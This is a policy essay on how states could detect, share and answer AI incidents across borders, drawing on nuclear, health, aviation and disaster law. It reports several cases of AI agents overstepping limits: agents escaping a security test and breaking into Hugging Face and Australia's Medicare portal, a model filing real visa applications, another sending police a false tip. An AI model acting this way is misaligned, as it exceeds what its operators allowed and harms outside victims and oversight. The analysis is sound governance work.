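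Each daily run of the OECD's tool covers events from one to four days earlier, which gives newspapers time to report them. That delay would make a tsunami warning centre useless, and an AI-driven attack that spread within hours would be over before it appeared in the tool. The OECD itself labels the tool an "automated media discourse monitor", and it is better at showing slow change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which are gaining or losing attention.

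The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, also depends on the press. TIME reported that the database's count rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because media interest had grown. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries between February and April 2026, but many described older events that the editors had missed, especially outside the English-language press. One editor had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans for such events. A harm in a country with few reporters, or one reported only in a language that nobody on the project reads, may never be counted.

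The AI trackers are held back because they cannot follow up on press reports. WHO also starts from press reports, but when its analysts find a worrying one, they can question a government that has accepted a duty to answer, which the OECD's staff cannot do. An office with the right to query the source state, and through it the developer, would bring a press archive closer to being a detection system, and it would cost little compared with a chain of ocean buoys.

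Government testing shows what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or help with a biological weapon. It does not detect incidents, just as a survey of a fault line shows where an earthquake is likely but does not register one. A December 2026 post on the OECD's blog, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, also points out that behaviour in controlled evaluations does not always predict what a system will do once people are using it. Testers do sometimes find real incidents, however. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research centre GovAI, reports that government evaluators were among those who brought that year's cases to light, along with independent researchers, the AI firms themselves and the companies that AI agents had broken into.

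The Future Society's six-pillar proposal for cross-border infrastructure would connect such sources. The organisation's summary describes the infrastructure as "internationally-distributed", which suggests something like IRMIS, with national parts and a common way of exchanging findings. In its wider work on cross-border incidents, The Future Society advocates common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning systems and coordinated response. A common framework would let officials in Nairobi and Seoul see that they had recorded the same failure. A secure channel would carry details too dangerous to publish, and an early warning system would alert governments that had not known to ask. Coordinated response comes later, once someone has identified the problem.

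All of this makes evidence easier to share, but someone has to find it first. In the report on its Athens session, The Future Society acknowledged that companies and agencies do not adequately document the AI systems they deploy, and that it is difficult to give anyone an effective incentive to disclose an incident.

### The evidence sits in company records

A seismometer in Australia can record an earthquake off Sumatra without Indonesia's cooperation. The best evidence of an AI incident, however, is usually a log on the developer's servers, which may show what a user typed, what the model answered, which tools an agent used and which account was responsible. The victim sees only the effects, and a foreign government learns of the incident only if someone reports it.

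In two cases from 2026, AI companies were slow to disclose incidents. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for a Washington policy institute, reports that the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have passed on its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

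Anthropic did better, but its case shows how little a victim may notice. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model the company was testing could not load a practice version of a US government form. The model instead found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. To a visa officer, these would have looked like the work of careless applicants. Anthropic reported the incident to the government itself and disclosed it in October.

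Companies do not necessarily read the logs they hold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. Other developers searched their own records only after this breach. They quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) wrote that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for.

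In most cases, companies also decide what they publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework from Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, although the company regularly described cases in which criminals and others had misused its models. Such reports are useful to foreign governments, but companies choose which cases to describe and when to publish them.

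### Three ways round the problem

Governments can require companies to report incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois will cut the ordinary deadline to 72 hours from the start of 2027. But Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent so far had clearly met the definition these laws share. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold, and the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report of it insufficient. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, though no federal statute clearly requires this. It put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

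GovAI recommends extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve. This requirement is probably more important for other countries than a 24-hour deadline, because an affected state may take weeks to trace an attack to a model, and the logs could be gone by then.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, objects to overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting. It argues that voluntary channels are better suited to weak signals and minor anomalies, and that a sweeping mandate could discourage companies from sharing early warnings at all. The forum's members would bear the burden of a mandate, which is a reason to discount the argument a little, but aviation gives it some support. American pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, which does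 not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main design decisions. A state could combine mandatory and voluntary reporting by compelling reports of the gravest events, such as stolen weights, and protecting companies that volunteer the rest. However, such a law would not make companies notice what they have overlooked, and a report filed in California would not by itself warn the Australian government.

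Outside monitoring does not depend on the company. Security researchers can set up decoy computers and record who attacks them. Regulators can watch public social networks, where anyone could see the wave of sexualised images from Grok. For some models, outside monitoring is the only option. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. Such a worm needs no account with any developer, so no developer has a log of it. Matias and Zhang also note that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

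Outside sensors such as decoy computers can record an intrusion, but they don't show whether a person or an agent was behind it, whose agent it was, or whether anybody intended the attack. GovAI therefore asks for more reliable ways of attributing an action to a particular agent. Private harm is even harder to detect. For example, no outside sensor picks up a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

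Victims can also pool what they know. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Participants would first agree on categories and the details to record. They would then look for a secure way to exchange reports, test the process, and decide whether a larger arrangement was workable. Wong argued that most information on frontier AI safety comes from developers, and that users run into things developers miss. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised expert talks among interested countries but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Thirty countries and the EU have given the idea some political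 backing by endorsing a call for control of frontier AI models, which urges governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

States could start this method soonest of the three, because it needs no permission from a company or the source state. Its value depends on the number of reports, because strange answers from one hospital's software can be recognized as part of an incident when forty hospitals in six countries report the same fault on the same morning. The method works poorly for breaches that victims do not notice, and companies may not report the ones they do notice for fear of harming their reputation.

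### Secrecy, privacy and free-riding

Unlike radiation readings, chat logs contain private information such as medical worries, legal trouble, company secrets and unpublished code. If fifty governments pooled their logs, intelligence services would want access to the archive, and some of those governments would search it for dissidents. A workable network would have to leave the logs with the developers and exchange only questions and answers. An affected state could send a developer the time of an intrusion and the internet addresses involved, and the developer would search its own records for a match. The state would learn whether the model was involved and little else. But it would have to trust the developer's answer, unless a public body in the source state, such as an AI institute, had the right to check the search.

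Warnings about AI can also be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's channels carry information about vulnerabilities, threats against models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A description of how to defeat a model's safeguards helps attackers as much as defenders until the developer fixes the flaw. The IAEA's *International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS)* describes a system available around the clock to all member states and international organisations. The agency can share radiation readings this widely because they do not help anyone cause a leak. An AI network would need at least two levels of access. Every member could get a short alert naming the affected product and a precaution to take, and a much smaller group could get the technical details. Governments that learn of an incident through espionage will be reluctant to share even the alert if it could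 expose their source.

Free-riding does little harm in the radiation network. Well over a hundred IAEA member states contribute no readings to IRMIS, but giving another country access takes almost no extra work, and the damage is limited to gaps on the map. Free-riding is more awkward with AI because companies in a few source states, chiefly the United States and China, hold most of the logs. Most other countries would receive far more from those records than they could give, but they could offer evidence of what goes wrong among their own users. A fault in an American model may do its first visible damage in a hospital in Jakarta, and the developer would want to hear about it before the same fault did damage in Chicago.

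## How one state tells another

No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn anyone when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. By the next afternoon Soviet officials knew the accident was grave enough to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, but they told no other government. Poland's monitoring stations detected the radioactive cloud on 28 April. From the following day Polish health workers gave about 10.5 million children stable iodine, which keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. Stable iodine works best if people take it before the cloud arrives or within a few hours. A warning from Moscow on the 26th would have helped those children more than extra instruments in Poland.

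Polish instruments also could not show how long the reactor would burn or what had gone wrong inside it. Only people at the plant could find that out. States depend even more heavily on notification in AI incidents, because the best evidence is usually in the developer's logs.

### The nuclear convention

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) legally requires states to notify other states of a nuclear accident if the release of radioactive material could be "of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers reactors, waste stores and other listed facilities. The government must give notice even if a private company runs the plant, because the convention covers any person or company under a member's "jurisdiction or control".

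The government sends two messages. The first goes "forthwith" to the IAEA and to every state that the accident may physically affect, and gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The IAEA passes it on to its own members and to any other state at risk. The second follows "promptly" and contains whatever the government knows about the cause, the likely course of the accident, the material released, the weather and the protective measures taken. The government must keep adding to it as the emergency develops. Each member also names a contact point available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date.

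An AI arrangement should copy the nuclear rule's two messages. OpenAI said it stayed silent for a month after the breach of Australia's Medicare portal because it wanted to finish its internal investigation first. That reason would not justify a delay under the nuclear rule, since the first message does not have to explain the cause.

The convention still leaves governments a lot of discretion. It doesn't specify how large a release must be to matter to another state, or how many hours "forthwith" allows. Governments report the information they have, and no inspector checks it. Members can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of that when it joins. The list of facilities omits nuclear weapons, and under Article 3 states "may" report accidents outside the list. In 1986 the five established nuclear powers made a non-binding declaration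 that they would report accidents with weapons.

In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. No government notified anyone of an accident, so Europe learned of the release from its own instruments, as it had with Chernobyl more than thirty years earlier. An international team of scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the release had no significance for another state.

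### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations give officials a procedure for deciding what to report. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, and its officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

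If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. Governments must always report four diseases, including smallpox, without going through the questions. For a second list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, they must always go through the questions, however routine a case may look.

Other states can also start the process. A government that finds evidence of a health danger outside its own territory, such as an infected traveller, must inform WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. When WHO asks a government to verify a rumour, the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. An AI arrangement would need both rules, because the affected state will often notice the harm before the source state admits to it.

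WHO's members amended the regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one, and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. Officials must now also apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, such as the one in Wuhan in December 2019. The 24 hours still start only when a government finishes its own assessment, so a local authority can delay notification by withholding information. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. An AI arrangement would need the United States as a member, because most of the leading developers are American.

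### Three links in the AI chain

A nuclear warning between states begins with domestic law. The operator of an American nuclear power plant must notify the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, and until it does, the US government has nothing to pass on to other states. A warning about an AI system can go from a company to its government, from one government to another, or from one company to another. Binding rules mainly cover warnings from companies to their governments.

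| Instrument | Who tells whom | Force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention, 1986 | The state of the accident tells the IAEA and states at risk | Treaty | "Forthwith" |
| International Health Regulations | Each government tells WHO | Binding | 24 hours after assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Developers tell state authorities | Law | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
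| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers tell state authorities | Law from 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers tell the EU's AI Office | Law | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it tell the AI Office | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US–China channel | Either government tells the other | Political agreement | None published |
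| Paris Declaration | Signatory governments and companies tell one another | Political declaration | None |

The binding rules for companies have the narrowest definitions. The European Commission's guidance is broader and counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding, as Fischer and Presta note. The widest definition is in voluntary guidance that three American agencies published in October 2026. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, and it asks developers to keep tamper-proof logs and reconstruct what the agent did.

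Inside the EU, the AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately when they learn of a serious incident with a high-risk system, although the July 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for those systems. No comparable duty exists outside the EU. California may pass the incident reports it receives to its governor, its legislature, its own agencies and the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. Australian officials could therefore be among the last to learn of an incident, even if the company reported it to California on time.

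General international law imposes only a limited duty on states to warn each other. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of a minefield in its waters. In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted articles under which a state should notify its neighbours of an emergency arising from hazardous activities on its territory. These articles are not binding, and they cover only harm through physical consequences, such as a flooded valley. They probably do not cover a foreign AI agent entering a government database.

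Companies have no general duty to warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information under their own arrangements, and a developer outside the forum relies on members to warn it voluntarily.

### Who told whom in 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, California's officials decided that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing an earlier, broader bill and signing this one (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by 24 August it was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company published its own technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate.

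GovAI reports that OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. The AI Office found the notification insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. European law does not require an independent investigation of such an incident or make developers share its lessons with the rest of the industry. The EU may have had no right to demand the report it received, and California, where OpenAI is based, had no right to one.

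In a smaller incident, an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications with the State Department. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, and made it public the same month it filed to sell shares.

Another incident from Anthropic's tests shows the limits of deadlines. In July one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of the tip. California's deadlines run from discovery, so even if the company had met a 24-hour deadline, the police would still have waited until late September.

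A notification treaty would have changed nothing in the visa or police cases, because the same country was both source state and affected state. The Hugging Face breach is less clear. A rule like the nuclear one, which applies only if the harm to another state is significant, would probably have excluded it, as California's did. The four health questions would have covered it, because two yeses are enough. It was unusual for agents to break into another company uninstructed, and there was a real risk that the effects would spread, because developers in many countries download models from Hugging Face. After a notification, other governments could have asked their own companies to search their logs. Several developers searched theirs only after the news was public, so a confidential alert would have gained whatever time passed between OpenAI's discovery and its announcement.

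The Medicare breach in Australia is the strongest case for a treaty. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered parts of the statistics service that were closed to the public. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI then sent its warning to a general public inbox in another country. A list of contact points like the IAEA's would have directed the warning to a responsible official. But a treaty binds governments, and the US government can forward only what it knows. No federal statute clearly required OpenAI to inform it. Members would also have to commit to making their own developers report incidents, as nuclear regulators do with plant operators. Otherwise, governments would have a duty to share information they never receive.

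### The line between Washington and Beijing

The two governments with the most developers under their control have begun to discuss this. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's Associated Press story *Bessent* (2026). Bessent had just met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the United States kept its chip export controls out of the proposal and that China had not yet said whether it accepted.

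The proposal was accepted within days. Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and their governments announced that they had agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The US fact sheet uses the term "SI incidents" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version uses "AI incidents" and is otherwise almost identical, judging by the wording in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference would matter if someone had to decide whether a fault in an ordinary hospital program counts as "super intelligence".

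As of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the other side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

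Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He did not mention progress on the incident channel in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

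A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for the channel than the Cold War hotline, to which newspapers compared it. The agreement obliged each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel still has no such rule for when a state must notify the other. In 1987 the two governments also agreed to open permanent centres for these notifications, staffed day and night.

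Even a well-specified line works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The AI channel is more likely to work for accidents, where the caller has something to explain and the other side wants to hear it, than for suspected attacks. The channel also leaves out third countries. Nothing published so far would oblige either government to tell Australia about an American or Chinese model that had broken into an Australian system.

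### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 includes more countries and is even less specific. The leaders of nine countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been on opposite ends of the summer's best-known breach. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

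In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories commit to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also accept that everyone in the industry is accountable according to their role. As part of this, developers commit to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training.

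The third commitment, to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", is the closest thing to a notification rule that these governments have endorsed. It covers all three links and includes "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, so the Hugging Face breach would fall within it. But on sharing such information, the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information, and exploring whether they need a "cooperation mechanism" and how much it should cover. They set no deadline, name no contact points and assign no institution to receive reports. The governments made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, who are to get secure and confidential channels for raising concerns.

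Judging by health and nuclear law, the missing parts would be easy to add. Nine governments could exchange telephone numbers in a week and agree on the contents of a first message soon after. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed, those governments could ask the two companies to send that message to every signatory at once, without waiting for the US government. Australia would receive it only if it joined.

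### Secrets and blame

A government or company that reports an incident gives evidence to anyone who might want to punish it. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face breach and let outsiders investigate. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Hoefer points out that engineers can use a candid report to prevent the next incident, but a prosecutor can use the same report to establish what the company knew and when. Other companies will certainly notice the lawsuit, and it may make them less willing to report incidents.

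States also worry about being punished for reporting. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, promptly and with good data. Within days dozens of governments had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating in Europe and WHO members are supposed to avoid unnecessary restrictions under the International Health Regulations. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for its skill at detecting variants.

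The usual proposal is to copy aviation, where people report mistakes without fear, but aviation's protections are limited. NASA's scheme for pilots protects only those who report within ten days, and it excludes crimes and accidents. It covers a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude without causing an accident, but not an airline whose aircraft had crashed. By analogy, it would not cover OpenAI after a real break-in.

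Aviation handles accidents differently, by separating the safety investigation from the lawsuit. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame. In the United States, a plaintiff cannot use the accident board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims' relatives can still sue the airline or the manufacturer, but they must prove the case from other evidence. A similar rule for AI would have let Bonta sue OpenAI while keeping the company's incident report out of the courtroom. GovAI similarly recommends that regulators pilot "safe harbor" arrangements for candid, early reports.

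Annex 13 also contains a notification duty that fits AI better than the nuclear one does. The state where an aircraft crashes must promptly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each of them may send a representative to join the investigation. The affected state therefore warns the source state, as must happen when a hospital in Jakarta finds a fault in an AI system before the developer does. The source state has a reason to welcome the warning, because it can take part in the investigation and defend its manufacturer's design.

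Protecting reports would probably get more companies to come forward sooner. It would not prevent them from losing customers or share value, though that risk did not stop Anthropic from disclosing its incidents just as it was preparing to sell shares. Protection between states would be even weaker. A treaty could provide that notification is not an admission of responsibility and leave compensation to other rules. It could not stop a government from blocking a foreign model after an alert, and it should not try, because the purpose of the alert may be to get a dangerous product disconnected. A state that reports a fault in one of its models must therefore expect to lose some business abroad, as South Africa lost its tourists.

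Secrecy is easier to deal with, at least for accidents. The nuclear convention does not require a state to disclose the reactor's design, and the state may mark the information it provides as confidential. The first alert about an AI system could be similarly limited. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China could start by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

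Notification is harder when someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, because the source state may suspect one of the governments it is supposed to notify. An alert would reveal to the thief that the theft had been discovered. Nuclear accidents do not raise this problem, because no government benefits from a neighbour's fallout. An AI arrangement would have to let the source state warn the most likely victims first and the suspect later, but a government could also use this exception to delay for worse reasons. A fixed limit of a few days would reduce the abuse. After that, the source state would have to tell every member that a copy had been stolen, even if it was not ready to name the thief.

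## Who may ask for help, and who must answer

A government may be unable to deal with a dangerous AI incident alone. Under disaster response law, it can ask other states for help, and those states decide whether to give it. Rescuers may not come uninvited. These rules suit an earthquake, after which other states send people and equipment to the stricken country. They suit an AI incident less well, because the best help may be for someone in another country to switch off a model or save its logs.

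### Consent and control

Foreign help requires the affected state's consent because sovereignty gives each state exclusive authority over its own territory. A foreign team that enters without permission breaks the law, even if it means to help. The affected state also keeps control of the relief operation, including, as Sommario notes, when it begins and ends. Article 10 of the International Law Commission's draft pairs this authority with a duty to protect the people on the state's territory. The Commission also reasons that the affected state should be in charge because it can judge the gravity of an emergency at home better than outsiders can.

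Under Article 3 of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the requesting state has overall direction of the assistance within its territory, but the assisting state names the person who supervises its own people and equipment.

Help that arrives over a network also needs consent, at least when a government provides it. A developer that repairs its own product can rely on its contract with the customer, but foreign officials have no such contract. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers. German police then used those servers to send infected machines around the world an update that deleted the program. Some of the governments concerned had probably not agreed. The update seems to have done no damage, but a health ministry that found foreign police changing the software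 in its hospitals might well object. Members of an AI arrangement could avoid the problem by consenting beforehand to a few specified acts, such as deleting a known malicious program.

### How a request works

Under Article 2 of the nuclear convention, a member that needs help can ask any other member, the IAEA or another international organisation, wherever the accident began. It must specify the scope and type of help it needs and, where practicable, give the other side enough information to work out how much it can provide. A government in an emergency may not know what it needs, in which case the two sides decide the scope and type together.

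A member that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help, then tell the requesting state what it could offer and on what terms. The convention sets no specific deadline, and it does not oblige the member to help or to give reasons for refusing. The duty to reply is still useful because a government that gets a quick refusal can ask someone else. The IAEA helps by passing requests to states that may have the right resources and by keeping information on the experts and equipment that members have said they could lend.

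States would probably not have joined on stricter terms. A radioactive cloud can reach the helping state as well as the victim, and few governments would promise to send their radiation specialists abroad while their own territory was at risk. AI incidents make this problem worse, because mutual assistance works best when disasters strike the members at different times. If one faulty model fails in thirty countries on the same morning, as the CrowdStrike update did, every government will want its own engineers at home.

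The nuclear form of request would otherwise work well for AI incidents. Suppose software in Indonesian hospitals starts giving dangerous answers. The health ministry might ask the source state to have the developer keep its logs, identify the last version without the fault and provide an engineer who can explain the fault. If the ministry did not yet know which model was responsible, it could say so and settle the details by consultation. For cyberattacks, United Nations guidance from 2021 recommends common templates for requests and replies, and suggests that a reply acknowledge the request and state the timeframe, scope and terms of any help.

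### When a government refuses help

Unlike the nuclear convention, the Law Commission's draft has a rule for a government that needs help and will not ask. Under Article 11, an affected state must seek outside help to the extent that a disaster "manifestly exceeds" its national capacity. The duty can therefore apply to only part of the response, as when a state has enough doctors but no helicopters. The Commission wrote "seek" instead of "request" to leave room for negotiation, because a state that requests help might appear to have consented to whatever another state then agrees to send. The affected state assesses its own capacity, but it must do so in good faith.

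Under Article 12, states and organisations may offer help but do not have to, and an offer does not count as interference. A state that receives a specific request must consider it quickly and reply, as under the nuclear convention, but a general appeal to the world does not create this duty. Sommario cites the rule on replies as Article 10(2), but it is Article 12(2) in the UN text.

Article 13 requires the affected state's consent to outside help and forbids the state to withhold it arbitrarily. Under the Commission's commentary, a state may refuse an offer if it is able and willing to cope by itself, if it has accepted enough help from elsewhere, or if the offer breaches humanitarian principles, for instance by favouring some victims over others. If none of these grounds applies and no other help is available, there is a strong inference that the refusal is arbitrary. A state that gives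 no reasons, or leaves an offer unanswered for too long, weakens its position.

Cyclone Nargis, which struck Myanmar on 2 May 2008, shows the resistance such rules can meet. About 138,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the Irrawaddy delta. The military government accepted supplies but wanted to distribute them itself, and it kept many foreign aid workers waiting weeks for visas. It turned back a rescue team that had arrived on a flight from Qatar. A week after the storm, it went ahead with a constitutional referendum in most of the country. American, French and British warships waited offshore with supplies but never received permission to land them.

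France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the UN Security Council authorise aid to Myanmar without its government's consent. China, Russia and others opposed this. The government gave way on 23 May, when its leader, Than Shwe, met the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and agreed to admit aid workers. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which Myanmar belonged, then ran the relief effort with the government and the UN.

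The Commission had only begun work on its articles the year before. Had Article 13 been in force, Myanmar's refusal would plainly have broken it, since the country could not cope and nobody else could make up the shortfall. But the generals would probably not have acted differently, because the draft contains no penalty and names no judge. They gave way to the UN's most senior official and to a regional body they already belonged to, which suggests that an AI arrangement should let neighbours and regional organisations, as well as great powers, carry offers of help.

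A government with failing AI systems could have better reasons to refuse help than Myanmar's did. Foreign engineers who repair a power company's network learn how it works, and they could leave something behind in it. Under the Commission's test, a refusal on these grounds might still look arbitrary, because the developer may be the only party able to help. An AI arrangement should therefore not treat a refusal as arbitrary just because no one else can help. Article 14 offers a better solution, since it lets the affected state attach conditions to help. A government could accept logs, a corrected version and advice by telephone, and still keep foreigners out of its networks. Myanmar's generals also wanted supplies without people, which cost lives after the cyclone because the victims needed medics and boat crews as much as rice. After a software failure, remote help may often be enough.

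The duty to seek help and the duty not to refuse it arbitrarily may not survive the treaty talks. China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would change "has the duty to" in Article 11 to "may" and remove the ban on arbitrary refusal from Article 13. China argues that nobody has defined "arbitrarily" and that other states could use the word as a pretext for interference. It also cites Russia, which saw only a moral and political duty; Brazil, which saw a right to seek help but no obligation; and the United Kingdom, which thought arbitrariness would be hard to establish. According to the United Nations' *Proposals for amendments*, 25 governments and the EU filed proposals in the first round. The United States sent its submission only after the preparatory committee had met.

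An AI arrangement could do without either duty in most cases, because a government whose payment systems or hospitals have failed usually wants help. The exception is when a country's own computers are spreading the harm, for example when a self-copying AI program has taken over thousands of machines there and is using them to attack other countries. A refusal of help then also concerns the countries under attack. Disaster law justifies the duty to seek help by the needs of the state's own population, but in this case the other countries would need that help just as much.

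### Where states do owe help

General international law does not oblige a state to help another after a disaster, but a treaty can. Sommario gives the example of Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster and its political authorities ask for help, the EU and the other members must give it. Declaration 37, which governments attached to the Lisbon Treaty, lets each member choose how to help. A member therefore cannot refuse, but it could meet the obligation by doing very little.

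AI incidents might already fall under Article 222, the EU's solidarity clause. The EU's 2013 cybersecurity strategy stated that a particularly serious cyber incident could justify invoking it, and a 2014 Council decision reserves it for crises that clearly overwhelm the affected member. The clause exists because EU members share a budget, a court and decades of cooperation, which a worldwide AI arrangement would lack. It also binds few of the governments that matter most. France is bound and can deal directly with Mistral AI, but the United States and China have no obligations under it.

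Outside the EU, the nearest rule is one of 11 norms for states' conduct in cyberspace that a UN expert group agreed in 2015. Under norm 13(h), a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack, and to requests to mitigate attacks from its own territory on such infrastructure. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, but adds that diplomats mix voluntary expectations with legal rules when they discuss them.

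The second half of the norm is close to what an AI incident requires, since under it a state should act at home to help a victim abroad. Under the 2021 guidance, states should offer whatever help is reasonably available but are not expected to guarantee a result.

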